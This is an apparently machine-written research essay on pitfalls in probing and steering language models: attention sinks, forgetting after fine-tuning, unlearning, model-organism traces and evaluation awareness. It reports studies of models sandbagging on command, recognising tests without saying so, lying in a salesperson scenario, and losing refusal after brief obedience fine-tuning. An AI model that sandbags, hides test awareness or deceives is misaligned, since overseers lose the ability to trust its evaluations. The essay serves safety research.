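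Steering ordinary tokens can disturb a sink more than steering the sink itself if the vector points along the massive dimensions, as a vector computed from averages over texts of different lengths would. For example, a head might give the first token a score of 10 because of its massive activation and give each of 99 other tokens a score of 0, so the first token gets 99.6% of the attention. If steering adds 40 to the other tokens along the massive dimension, they have about 37% of the first token's value in that dimension after rescaling, and their scores rise to 3.7 if the queries stay the same. The first token's share then drops to 84%, and the head, which had been almost switched off, starts copying information from ordinary tokens.

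Subtracting the same vector would lower their scores to −3.7 and leave the head switched off. Adding the vector could therefore damage the model while subtracting it would not, at least through this head. The opposite-sign calculation would count half of that damage as a genuine effect.

Ablation carries a different risk, that of removing the sink. If c is the cosine between the ablated direction and a massive dimension with the value 1,000, about 1,000 × (1 − c²) remains after ablation. A direction with a cosine of 0.1 leaves 990, so the sink should remain. The difference vector from the texts of 20 and 25 tokens has a cosine of 0.995 and leaves only 10. Ablating that "deception direction" would remove almost all of the massive activation and might remove the sink with it.

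Steering in a very early layer could also change whether massive activations form. In Llama-3.2-1B, the controlling entry had to fall from 8.81 to below −2.5 to switch off the sink, a large change for an input whose other entries are mostly under 2. An ordinary steering vector added at the first token would be unlikely to do this by accident. Creating new massive activations may be easier. When Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random vectors with the largest value in entry 894, the output had massive activations. This did not happen when the largest value was in either of two other entries. A steering vector with a large component in entry 894 might therefore produce massive activations at many tokens, but only if researchers add it before the second layer's MLP.

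### Checks for sinks and massive activations

The easiest check is to refit the probe with the first token left out of every average, which removes the s/T term and leaves only μ. If every text begins with the same token, this removes only information about length, so a large fall in AUROC means that the probe was relying on length.

Researchers should also look for sinks elsewhere by listing the tokens that receive the most attention and those with the largest activation norms at the layer they study. Both lists are necessary because a token can be a sink without having a massive activation. A fall in AUROC after leaving out these later sinks is ambiguous, because the probe may have relied on the number of newlines or on a real summary stored at a full stop.

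Matching lengths can help distinguish these cases. Researchers can select pairs of equal length, or cut the longer text, and then count the sinks in each half of the dataset. They can also report the AUROC of length alone. In the example with overlapping lengths, that baseline would be 0.85, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.86 would give little evidence that it detects anything beyond length. Padding the shorter texts equalises s/T but also mixes the filler's activations into the average.

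Standardising means subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops one dimension from dominating cosine similarity if researchers leave out the sinks first. Suppose they leave in a sink, so that one token in 20 has the value 1,000 and the others have values near 1. The standard deviation is then about 218, and a difference of 1 between two ordinary tokens shrinks to 0.005, which almost erases any information those tokens carry in this dimension.

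Standardising doesn't remove a length confound, however. If half the averages are 50 and half are 40, standardising turns them into 1 and −1. The dimension is no longer larger than the others, but it still separates the two classes perfectly.

Researchers can also check whether the result holds without the dimensions that have the largest activations. For a probe, they can delete those dimensions from its input without changing the model. If the AUROC stays about the same, the probe didn't depend on them. A drop doesn't prove that the result is an artefact, because these dimensions can carry useful information at ordinary tokens. Researchers should compare it with the drop from deleting the same number of other dimensions, and repeat the test without the sink tokens.

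Removing the dimensions inside the model is a much more drastic test because it can disable the sinks and damage the model's abilities. The experiment with entry 894 shows that this test also requires more than one replacement value.

For steering, the equivalent check is to compare sink scores before and after the intervention. Researchers should run the steered and unsteered models on the same fixed text, because answers of different lengths would have different scores even without steering. They should also report the scores for each head. If 4 of a layer's 32 heads fall from 0.9 to 0.1 and the rest don't change, the layer's average falls by only 0.1.

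A lower sink score shows that steering changed attention, but not that the change in attention altered the behaviour. Control directions matched on off-target KL can show whether the drop is specific to the steering vector. A more direct test is to restore the attention that the affected heads originally gave to the sink, keep the rest of the intervention, and measure the behaviour again. If the behaviour returns to its unsteered level, the steering effect depended on disrupting the sink. If it doesn't, disrupting the sink in those heads can't be the main explanation.

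## Forgetting after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which can change what the model knows, how its activations represent that knowledge and how later layers use it. Probes and steering vectors don't change the weights, so forgetting can mislead researchers only when they compare different models or different stages of training. They may make such a comparison without noticing. In the salesperson example, the researchers called the assistant's false answers lies because the underlying model had learned about the fault, but the assistant was later trained on sales scripts and may have forgotten it.

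Forgetting is catastrophic if training on new data destroys earlier abilities, and spurious if performance falls although the underlying knowledge is still there. Researchers who compare a model with its fine-tuned version can make three mistakes:

- An old deception probe fails on the fine-tuned model, and they conclude that the representation of deception is gone. It may only have moved.
- The fine-tuned model deceives less, and they conclude that training removed the behaviour. The model may have lost an ability that deception requires.
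- The two models' activations differ, and they conclude that the difference represents the trained behaviour. It may reflect the topic of the training data, or simply the effect of more training.

### Why an old probe can fail

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation. Each example's probe score then changes by w·c. If deceptive answers used to score between 1 and 3 and honest ones between −3 and −1, a change of −4 puts every deceptive answer below the old threshold of 0. The probe now detects no deceptive answers, although its AUROC is still 1. As with data from a new source, researchers need the AUROC as well as the accuracy.

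Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that separates the two classes. If this direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the distance between the class averages of the old probe's scores shrinks to cos θ times its original value. The table assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that the averages start three standard deviations apart.

| Rotation | Share of the distance kept | AUROC of the old probe |
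|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.983 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.967 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.856 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.500 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.144 |

A moderate rotation therefore reduces the probe's performance very little. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: a chat model and a model trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

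Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. In the models trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, these rotated about as far as the safety direction did, so the rotation isn't evidence that training affected safety in particular. On a second test set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they may rely partly on alarming words. A probe can keep relying on such words after fine-tuning, so the fact that these probes still worked doesn't show that they detect harm.

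Larger changes can make an old classifier useless while leaving the information intact. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network whose features swap positions. The old classifier then reads the wrong feature in every position, but a new classifier could learn the new order. The paper therefore defines representation forgetting as the accuracy of a probe trained on the original network minus the accuracy of a new probe trained on the later network.

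In one experiment on image classifiers, training on a second task reduced a network's accuracy on the first from 85% to 63%, while the accuracy of newly trained probes fell by only 5.7 points. In another, accuracy on the first of ten tasks fell from 82.2% to 20.8% after training on all ten, but a newly trained probe reached 64.8%. Most of the apparent forgetting was a mismatch between the features and the classifier.

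*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) also studied image models, and corrected this kind of mismatch with a linear transformation that realigned the changed features before probing. This restored most of the lost accuracy, but some of the loss remained for all but one of the training methods tested, which suggests that part of the information was gone or had become harder to read.

### Comparing two probes with behaviour

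Three measurements help separate these cases: the AUROC of the old probe on the fine-tuned model, the AUROC of a new probe trained on that model, and the behaviour itself. In the table, "high" means close to the original AUROC and "low" means close to 0.5.

| Old probe | New probe | Behaviour | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Same | No sign of forgetting |
| High | High | Changed | Information kept, but unused or used differently |
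| Low | High | Same | Representation moved, and later layers adapted |
| Low | High | Changed | Representation moved, and the model may no longer use it |
| Low | Low | Changed | Information lost or no longer linear |
| Low | Low | Same | Information no longer linear, or now at another layer or token |
| High | Low | Either | A fault in the new probe, such as too few training examples |

The last row points to a fault because the old probe is a linear classifier. If it still works on the new model, a linear probe trained well on that model should work at least as well. An old probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 counts as a case of moved representations, since reversing its sign would make it useful again.

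The comparison is cleanest when both models process the same texts. If each model writes its own answers, the fine-tuned one may deceive less often, leaving the new probe few deceptive examples to learn from. Fixed texts avoid this but create another problem for deception probes, because a model may represent its own lies differently from someone else's.

### Information the model no longer uses

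Even if a new probe succeeds, the model may no longer use the information the probe finds. The probe learns to read the activations from labelled examples, but the model's later layers read them with their own weights. Fine-tuning may have changed the activations or those weights so that they no longer match.

A new probe can even score higher than the model did when it first learned the task. Davari and colleagues trained a network with a single pass through the data. Its accuracy on the first task was 18.6% right after learning it and 12.2% after ten tasks, but a new probe on the final network reached 39.8%. That is more than twice the network's original accuracy, so it can't measure only how much of the original skill survived. It also reflects what the probe learned from its own training examples, and perhaps features that the network acquired from later tasks.

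A language model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained version (trained further to act as an assistant), by asking whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. On average, post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity, measured as the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, by 0.34.

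On another task, post-training had the opposite effect. Probes could tell true from false negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers, while their post-trained versions did. Someone who tested only the answers might have concluded that post-training had taught these models about negation.

Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. This improved the model's answers on newspaper and textbook texts but inverted them on chat messages, where the scores of a probe trained on news texts were also inverted. The probes on the texts themselves changed little, so fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model turned its representations into an answer.

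Here too, an intervention is needed to test what the answers depend on. Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). From the middle layers onwards, swapping the activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change in the authorship answers, but swapping those at the tokens of the text itself did not.

### Spurious forgetting in language models

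Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* after an experiment on refusal. Llama 2 7B Chat began with a safety score of 100% on a set of harmful requests. The team fine-tuned it on ten examples that recast the assistant as absolutely obedient, and its score dropped to 0%. They then fine-tuned it on ten other harmful requests paired with refusals, and the score rose to about 99%. A researcher who studied only the obedient version might have concluded that it had lost its representation of refusal.

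The recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The score is 100% minus the rate at which the model complies, so a model that had only learned to refuse everything would also score 100%. Giving the same ten refusals to a model without safety training would show how much of the recovery came from the refusals alone.

The team's main experiment is better designed. They trained a language model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday and a university. They then taught it to answer questions about these people (the old task), and finally trained it on questions about 20,000 new people (the new task). Within 150 training steps on the new task, accuracy on the old one fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

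To test whether the model still had the facts, the team fine-tuned it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Questions about one person don't reveal another person's birthday, so this training could restore the format of the old task but not the missing facts. Accuracy on the test half was nearly 100% when the retraining began from the model at step 150, and 96% when it began from the model at the end of the new task. This shows that the model had kept nearly all of the facts, even though it had seemed to lose most of them.

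Zheng and colleagues summarise this as

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

Task alignment here means a model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task, and has nothing to do with its values. The plus sign doesn't mean literal addition, because a model needs both knowledge and task alignment to perform the task. A model with all the knowledge and no task alignment would score close to zero rather than half.

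They trace the loss to the direction of the weight updates. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same space as training on the old task had, and appear to have undone it. Later steps changed them in nearly perpendicular directions, especially in the lowest layers. A short calculation shows why such changes can preserve information. Take a layer that multiplies its input X by a matrix W, and suppose training adds ΔW with WᵀΔW = 0. Then

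(WX)ᵀ(ΔWX) = Xᵀ(WᵀΔW)X = 0

The change in the output is orthogonal to every original output, so it adds to them without overwriting them. The full argument covers only a stack of linear layers with small weights, not attention. In that network, small changes accumulate from layer to layer, which suggested freezing the lowest layers during training on the new task.

| Method | Accuracy on old task | Accuracy on new task |
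|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Best alternative without stored data | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Mixing in 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Mixing in 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

The second row is the best result among methods that kept accuracy on the new task above 99%. Freezing helps, but it leaves the model far below the 96% that retraining recovered. In the refusal experiment, the model complied with 99.8% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning on the obedience examples. Freezing three layers reduced this to 79.6%, and freezing six reduced it to 1.2%. But freezing can hinder learning. When the team taught a model a series of new facts, freezing six layers throughout lowered its success rate from 62.5% to 51.5%.

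### Forgetting that reverses during training

A model can also recover old knowledge without seeing any old examples. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two groups of invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers to each question in half so that, for example, A's employers all came from one half of the list and B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

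Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly in both groups, without the collapse and recovery.

The team explains this with a simple memory model. Each fact has a key made of a shared part μ and an individual part e:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

Here α measures how much the keys have in common. The individual parts are nearly at right angles to one another, so the dot product of any two keys is about α. The hidden state for an old fact a therefore changes at a rate of approximately

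dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on a, so all the old facts move together. Since every new answer lies in B's half, this shared movement favours B's half, and the model stops giving A's answers. What distinguishes one old fact from another hardly changes.

The recovery depends on the rescaling of activations. If the shared shift has length s and a fact's individual part has length σ, rescaling leaves the individual part with a share σ/√(s² + σ²) of its former size. With s three times σ, that is 32%. At first this helps the model learn, because its individual guesses about the new people are wrong. Once it has learned their individual facts, the shift weakens these too. After the first steps, the shift changes at a rate of

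ds/dt = −(a positive factor) × sγ

where γ measures how strongly the individual parts favour the correct new answers. While γ is negative, the shift grows, and once γ becomes positive, it shrinks and the old facts become available again. The slow decline comes from smaller changes specific to each fact, which keep accumulating.

Palit and colleagues then tested the explanation by intervening on the small language model. For each type of question, they subtracted the average change in the old facts' logits since fine-tuning began. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. Keeping only the average change still produced a collapse and recovery, though a shallower one.

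Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned the open model OLMo 2 1B on new facts with different answers from the old facts they tracked. Recall of the old facts collapsed whether the new facts were about invented people or real products, but training then reversed the collapse only when they were about invented people. The researchers think the collapse persisted with products because a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful. However, the two kinds of facts also differ in other ways, and the team tested only one pretrained model.

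In both cases, removing the largest component of each weight matrix's update restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest component also undid some of the new learning, but at equal accuracy on the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the trained model had.

A shared shift like this at the layer a deception probe uses could make the probe's threshold wrong without changing its AUROC, as with the vector c. Changes that differ from example to example would be harder to correct because they alter how the probe ranks the examples.

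### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Machine unlearning trains a model to behave as if it had never seen part of its training data. Developers might use it to remove dangerous knowledge. An unlearned model that no longer gives the answers could have lost the knowledge or just be suppressing it.

Several studies find that unlearning mostly suppresses information rather than removing it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained a small decoder on each layer of unlearned language models to produce the supposedly forgotten answers, then tested it on answers it had not been trained on. The decoders could still recover much of the information, and the unlearning methods had mainly made the model's output insensitive to it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found the same in image classifiers, where unlearning had mostly changed the final classifier and left earlier layers' representations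 of the forgotten classes in place.

A probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, because a network that was never trained on a class may still have features that can identify it. For example, a classifier trained on cars and ships may separate lorries from birds quite well. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore includes networks retrained without the forgotten class. Several of its unlearned networks never gave the correct class, although a linear probe could still recover it well. The paper treats probing as a useful check but not a full measure of whether unlearning matches retraining.

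A failed probe can wrongly suggest that a model has forgotten something. *Compared to What?* (2026) calibrated its tests on language models whose state was known, including some that had never learned the facts and some that knew them but suppressed them. Linear probes could tell these apart. Probes recovered no more from models treated with a method called NPO than from models that had never learned the facts, but the NPO-treated models relearned the facts much faster than a model that had never known them.

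The unlearned models also gave the correct answers far lower probabilities than a model that had never learned them did. This was the only sign that identified every unlearned model. It resembles a below-chance score from a sandbagging model.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) warns that training a model directly against a probe can reverse the signal the probe reads instead of removing it. A fall in AUROC from 0.9 to 0.1 is therefore not evidence of removal. If the signal were gone, a newly trained probe should have an AUROC of about 0.5. As a matched control, the paper pairs the memorised text with a paraphrase of the same length and style that the model hasn't memorised.

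Unlearning can also destroy knowledge it was meant to leave alone. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated harmless questions related to the removed content and in other areas where the model might fail. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer. This isn't the error rate in ordinary use, because the questions came from a search for failures. But standard benchmarks missed the damage, and a test of dangerous knowledge could have counted nonsensical responses as successful removal.

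*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) separately measures how much unlearning harms the knowledge a model should keep and whether brief retraining restores what it should have forgotten. Forgetting can be reversible, catastrophic (the paper's term for collateral damage), both or neither. If performance on dangerous questions falls from 80% to 25% and returns to 78% after retraining, the forgetting is reversible. If performance on harmless questions has also fallen from 80% to 30%, it is catastrophic too.

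### Traces of the training topic

Researchers often fine-tune a model to show an unwanted behaviour and then test whether their methods can find that behaviour. These models, called model organisms, are usually fine-tuned on narrow data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes these models unusually easy to identify.

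They took 33 model organisms, including models trained on false facts about baking and on risky financial advice. For each one, they ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = mean(h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

Adding δ to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text similar to its training data, even in response to unrelated prompts. For example, when asked for a joke, a model trained on false baking facts produced something like a recipe. An AI agent that had the results of this analysis and could send the models five prompts identified the general aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of the model organisms, compared with 39% for an agent without the analysis, even with 50 prompts.

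This is a serious problem for a probe that compares a deceptive model organism with its original. If the training data consists of deceptive financial advice, δ contains a finance component as well as whatever deception adds, and it is present even when the model processes text about football. A probe could tell the two models apart perfectly from this constant difference. Steering with δ could also reproduce deceptive financial advice even if δ does not isolate a direction for deception.

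Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, because a model trained only on baking text can reduce its errors by always predicting baking text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation along δ with the same part from the original model. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in two of the models but not in the third, where control replacements were also disruptive. The control directions were differences between the original model's activations at random pairs of tokens, which are more likely than random directions to affect the model's predictions.

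Training on broad chat data left few or no such traces. A method that finds the hidden behaviour in a narrow model organism may therefore do much worse on a model that learned the behaviour in ordinary training.

### Controls for comparing models

The most useful control is a second model, fine-tuned from the same starting point for the same length of time, but on data without the target behaviour. Suppose a deception probe trained on the original model has an AUROC of 0.95 on that model, 0.70 on a model fine-tuned to deceive and 0.74 on the control. The AUROC falls by 0.25 on the model fine-tuned to deceive and by 0.21 on the control, so only 0.04 of the fall can be attributed to training in deception. Repeating the control with several random seeds would show whether that 0.04 is more than chance variation.

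The control fine-tuning run should match the target run in number of steps, learning rate and data format, and its data should be equally narrow. A model trained on deceptive sales scripts would look very different from one trained on varied conversations just because narrow data leaves traces in the model. Honest sales scripts about the same products make a better control for deception. Scripts about unrelated products can show what narrow training does in general, but they leave the product topic as a confound.

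Briefly retraining a fine-tuned model on a few old examples tests whether an ability is hidden rather than lost. For facts, researchers should retrain on some questions and test on others, as Zheng and colleagues did, so that retraining can't supply the answers. For behaviours such as refusal, a few examples can teach a general rule, so researchers should also give the same training to a model that never had the behaviour. If, for example, the fine-tuned model recovers after 20 steps and the other model needs 200, the fine-tuned one probably kept something that helps it relearn. If both need 20, the recovery shows only that the behaviour is easy to learn.

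In the salesperson example, the researchers could retrain the assistant on questions about faults in other products and then ask about the original fault. A correct answer would suggest that the knowledge had survived. But it wouldn't show that the 25 earlier errors were lies, because the assistant may have been unable to access that knowledge at the time.

Mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data reduces the traces of narrow training. In experiments with 40,000 fine-tuning examples, Minder and colleagues found that adding 4,000 pretraining texts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000 texts, their agents could no longer reliably identify the aim of the training. But adding just 4,000 also made a Llama model learn the intended false facts less well. Researchers therefore have to check that the behaviour they want to study is still there, or they may mistake a weaker behaviour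 for a cleaner representation.

General ability also needs measuring at every saved checkpoint. A checkpoint taken during a collapse like the one Palit and colleagues observed would make a large loss look permanent, even though further training partly reverses it. When Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama model on eight tasks in sequence, accuracy on some tasks similarly fell, occasionally to zero, and then rebounded. If deception falls and recovers at the same checkpoints as general ability, lost ability is a more likely explanation than a change in the model's tendency to deceive. The tests should include the knowledge the model would need to deceive, such as what is wrong with the product.

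## The checks applied to one case: evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers claim that models represent it internally and that suppressing this representation changes how they behave. Every rival explanation covered so far could apply to these claims. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested some of these explanations, with mixed results.

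### Why the claims matter

Developers often test a model's safety by giving it a chance to misbehave, such as an opportunity to blackmail someone. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may reveal little about how it would act in real use. Anthropic left the full results of three such scenarios out of its system card (the report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the model often said it was in a test and probably recognised this even when it didn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

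Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with when a model recognises a test without saying so, because nobody reading the output would notice. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open-weight models almost never mentioned being tested in scenarios of this kind. They could have failed to recognise the test, or recognised it and not mentioned it. A probe might distinguish the two, and steering might show how a model behaves once it no longer recognises the test.

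Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the company's first to include evaluations based on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in the activations of the later Claude Mythos Preview and studied whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour.

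Evaluation awareness makes a test unreliable when the model becomes suspicious only in the test environment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a model may also become suspicious because of the task itself. If real users set the same tasks, the model will be just as suspicious in deployment, so the test still represents its behaviour there.

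### How researchers built the directions

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct questions such as whether it was aware of being evaluated. They subtracted the activations at the answer "No" from those at "Yes" to get a direction for their probe. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results. On prompts labelled as testing or deployment in the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), the probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.517 for random directions. The team chose the layer by its score on these same prompts, so 0.816 is somewhat inflated.

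Heidari and colleagues derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, with one version in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They tested it on six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At each model's best layer, the direction separated prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real ChatGPT conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Random directions stayed close to 0.5.

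In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) studied three models with 32 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. They had a language model mark passages where the reasoning suggested that the user might be running a test. Probes distinguished these passages from others with 92.7% to 95.4% accuracy. Much of this may come from the wording, since the marked passages contain phrases such as "the user might be testing". When the probe for QwQ-32B instead read the last token of the request, before the model had written any reasoning, accuracy fell from about 95% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. The lower figure is a fairer measure of what the model had already represented at that point.

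### Dataset format

If probes respond to format, they should misclassify an ordinary request as a test when it looks like a benchmark question. Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of this. Prompts that their probe classified as tests often had more structure, and some of the real users' prompts it misclassified were maths problems. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.584, and the number of special characters alone gave 0.598. Neither feature explains the probe's score by itself, but other features of the layout still could.

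*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained a standard probe to separate benchmark questions from users' requests of similar length, then had a language model rewrite some of the requests as benchmark questions. A second probe was trained on all four combinations of format and purpose. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

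| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational lines from a benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly. Making users' requests sound academic without changing their structure had almost no effect on the output, so the probe was responding to layout rather than tone.

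The second probe's success is weaker evidence of evaluation awareness than it looks. The conversational lines were the opening turns of dialogues in the MuTual benchmark. An opening turn gives little sign that it comes from a test, so the probe's 100% score on held-out lines suggests that it had learned to recognise MuTual. Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench or HarmBench as a test.

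*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying probes built from other prompts to Devbunova's data. Across ten Gemma models, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.70, but the average over all layers was only 0.51. The best layer ranged from the second to the forty-seventh. The highest of several dozen scores would be above 0.5 even if no layer carried a signal, so the 0.70 should be compared with the best layer's AUROC for random directions.

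Nayan and colleagues also argue that the representation survives changes in format. They trained a probe on SAD prompts for Gemma 2 9B and tested it on rewritten ones. The model's own accuracy at recognising tests fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or more. But the rewrites added the same instructions to every prompt, such as a request to answer in a particular format, and left the original differences between testing and deployment prompts in place. A probe that relied on those differences would also have kept a high AUROC.

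The effect of format may depend on model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes like Nguyen and colleagues' to compare models of different sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models rely less on format. If so, Devbunova's result for an 8-billion-parameter model may not apply to frontier models. However, the 2026 study plots how far each AUROC lies from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that consistently mistakes deployment for testing counts as a strong signal.

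When Heidari and colleagues averaged over tokens in Nemotron 49B, the middle layers had an AUROC of about 0.3 on MASK. The same direction separated the sources there and on two other benchmarks, but on MASK the order was reversed. A direction whose meaning reverses between benchmarks can't represent being tested in general.

### Push size

Steering too strongly towards evaluation awareness could make a model talk about tests without treating the situation as a test. Heidari and colleagues added vectors up to the length of the average activation and graded answers from 0 to 3 for signs that the model recognised an evaluation. Steering raised the average score by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, from starting values below 0.1. The vector came from prompts that mention an evaluator, so strong steering might only have made words like "evaluator" more likely, as happened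 with the joy and lying vectors in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments.

The team didn't compare the size of the steering vectors with the natural difference between the two kinds of prompt, so we can't tell whether the effects began at a normal steering strength. Steering in the opposite direction didn't consistently lower the score, but the score was already near its minimum.

The choice of grader also affects this kind of result. The team's strict grader found signs of evaluation awareness in 3% to 6% of unsteered answers from the trained versions of Olmo3, while a looser one found them in 57% to 67%. The team read 80 answers that only the looser grader had scored highly. Four mentioned an evaluation, and the others mostly discussed the role or instructions the model had received. The looser grader would therefore have counted ordinary reasoning about a task as evaluation awareness.

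Steering can also fail because it is too weak. Nguyen and colleagues steered with their probe directions at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0 to try to stop the model sandbagging, with negligible effect. They suggest that the model doesn't use these directions to sandbag. But they had normalised the directions, and if the vectors had length 1 before scaling, the steering may have been too weak to show whether the model uses them.

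Nayan and colleagues found almost no effect from steering one layer in three models, but a clear effect from steering three layers at once in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They conclude that the intervention has to cover several layers, but the comparison doesn't establish this because it changes the model as well as the number of layers.

### Capability loss

Nguyen and colleagues' sandbagging experiment shows how capability loss can look like success. They used 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, with four options each. The model answered 58.6% correctly, but only 15.6% when told to sandbag. They then steered with features from a sparse autoencoder and measured how much of the 43-point gap each one closed:

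recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6) / (58.6 − 15.6)

The most effective feature recovered 25% of the gap. Features related to sandbagging, deception, testing and multiple-choice answers did better than most others, but one unrelated feature, for Japanese emoticons and cutesy expressions, recovered 21.8%. The results therefore may not show that suppressing evaluation awareness restores hidden ability.

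Guessing explains both results. A model that guesses gets 25% right, so its recovery would be (25 − 15.6)/43, or 21.9%. The emoticon feature brought accuracy to almost exactly 25%, and the best feature brought it to about 26.4%, which is within sampling error of 25% for 1,000 questions. Because the sandbagging model scored well below chance, an intervention could raise its accuracy just by damaging its ability to identify the right answers. Nguyen and colleagues say that the features may only have introduced noise.

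By contrast, adding a sentence to the prompt that said the model was in deployment recovered 83% of the gap, raising accuracy to about 51%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model still had the knowledge. But the added sentence may have weakened the instruction to sandbag rather than changed whether the model represented the situation as a test. To check whether steering with the features damages the model's abilities, researchers could steer it without the sandbagging instruction and see whether its accuracy falls from the normal 58.6% towards 25%.

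In Nayan and colleagues' experiment on Llama, damage to the model is a less likely explanation. Adding the vector lowered accuracy by 3.0 percentage points on school maths and 1.2 on academic knowledge, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.9 and 1.6 points. Steering towards "evaluation" raised compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 points, and steering towards "deployment" lowered it by 7.5. Damage would normally move compliance in the same direction in both cases. The test had 200 requests, so each change is a net 15 answers.

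### Control directions

Nayan and colleagues report in their abstract that steering affected three tasks while random controls did not. Their detailed results for one task are less clear. They asked Llama whether each of 500 conversations came from a test or real use, while adding or subtracting a vector at three layers.

| Intervention | Test conversations called tests | Real conversations called tests | AUROC |
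|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 67.1% | 0.676 |
| Learned vector subtracted | 51.8% | 46.3% | 0.601 |
| Random vector subtracted | 84.9% | 78.6% | 0.608 |
| Learned vector added | 85.2% | 82.8% | 0.552 |
| Random vector added | 71.0% | 57.5% | 0.685 |

Subtracting the random vector reduced the AUROC almost as much as subtracting the learned one, so the drop from subtraction is not evidence that the learned vector represents evaluation awareness. The larger drop from adding the learned vector is better evidence, since adding the random vector didn't reproduce it.

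The percentages are also evidence for the learned vector. Subtracting it lowered the share of conversations the model called tests by 21 to 27 points, and adding it raised the share by 6 to 16 points. The random vector changed the share by 6 to 12 points, so the fall stands out more than the rise. With only one random vector for comparison, it is hard to say how unusual either change is.

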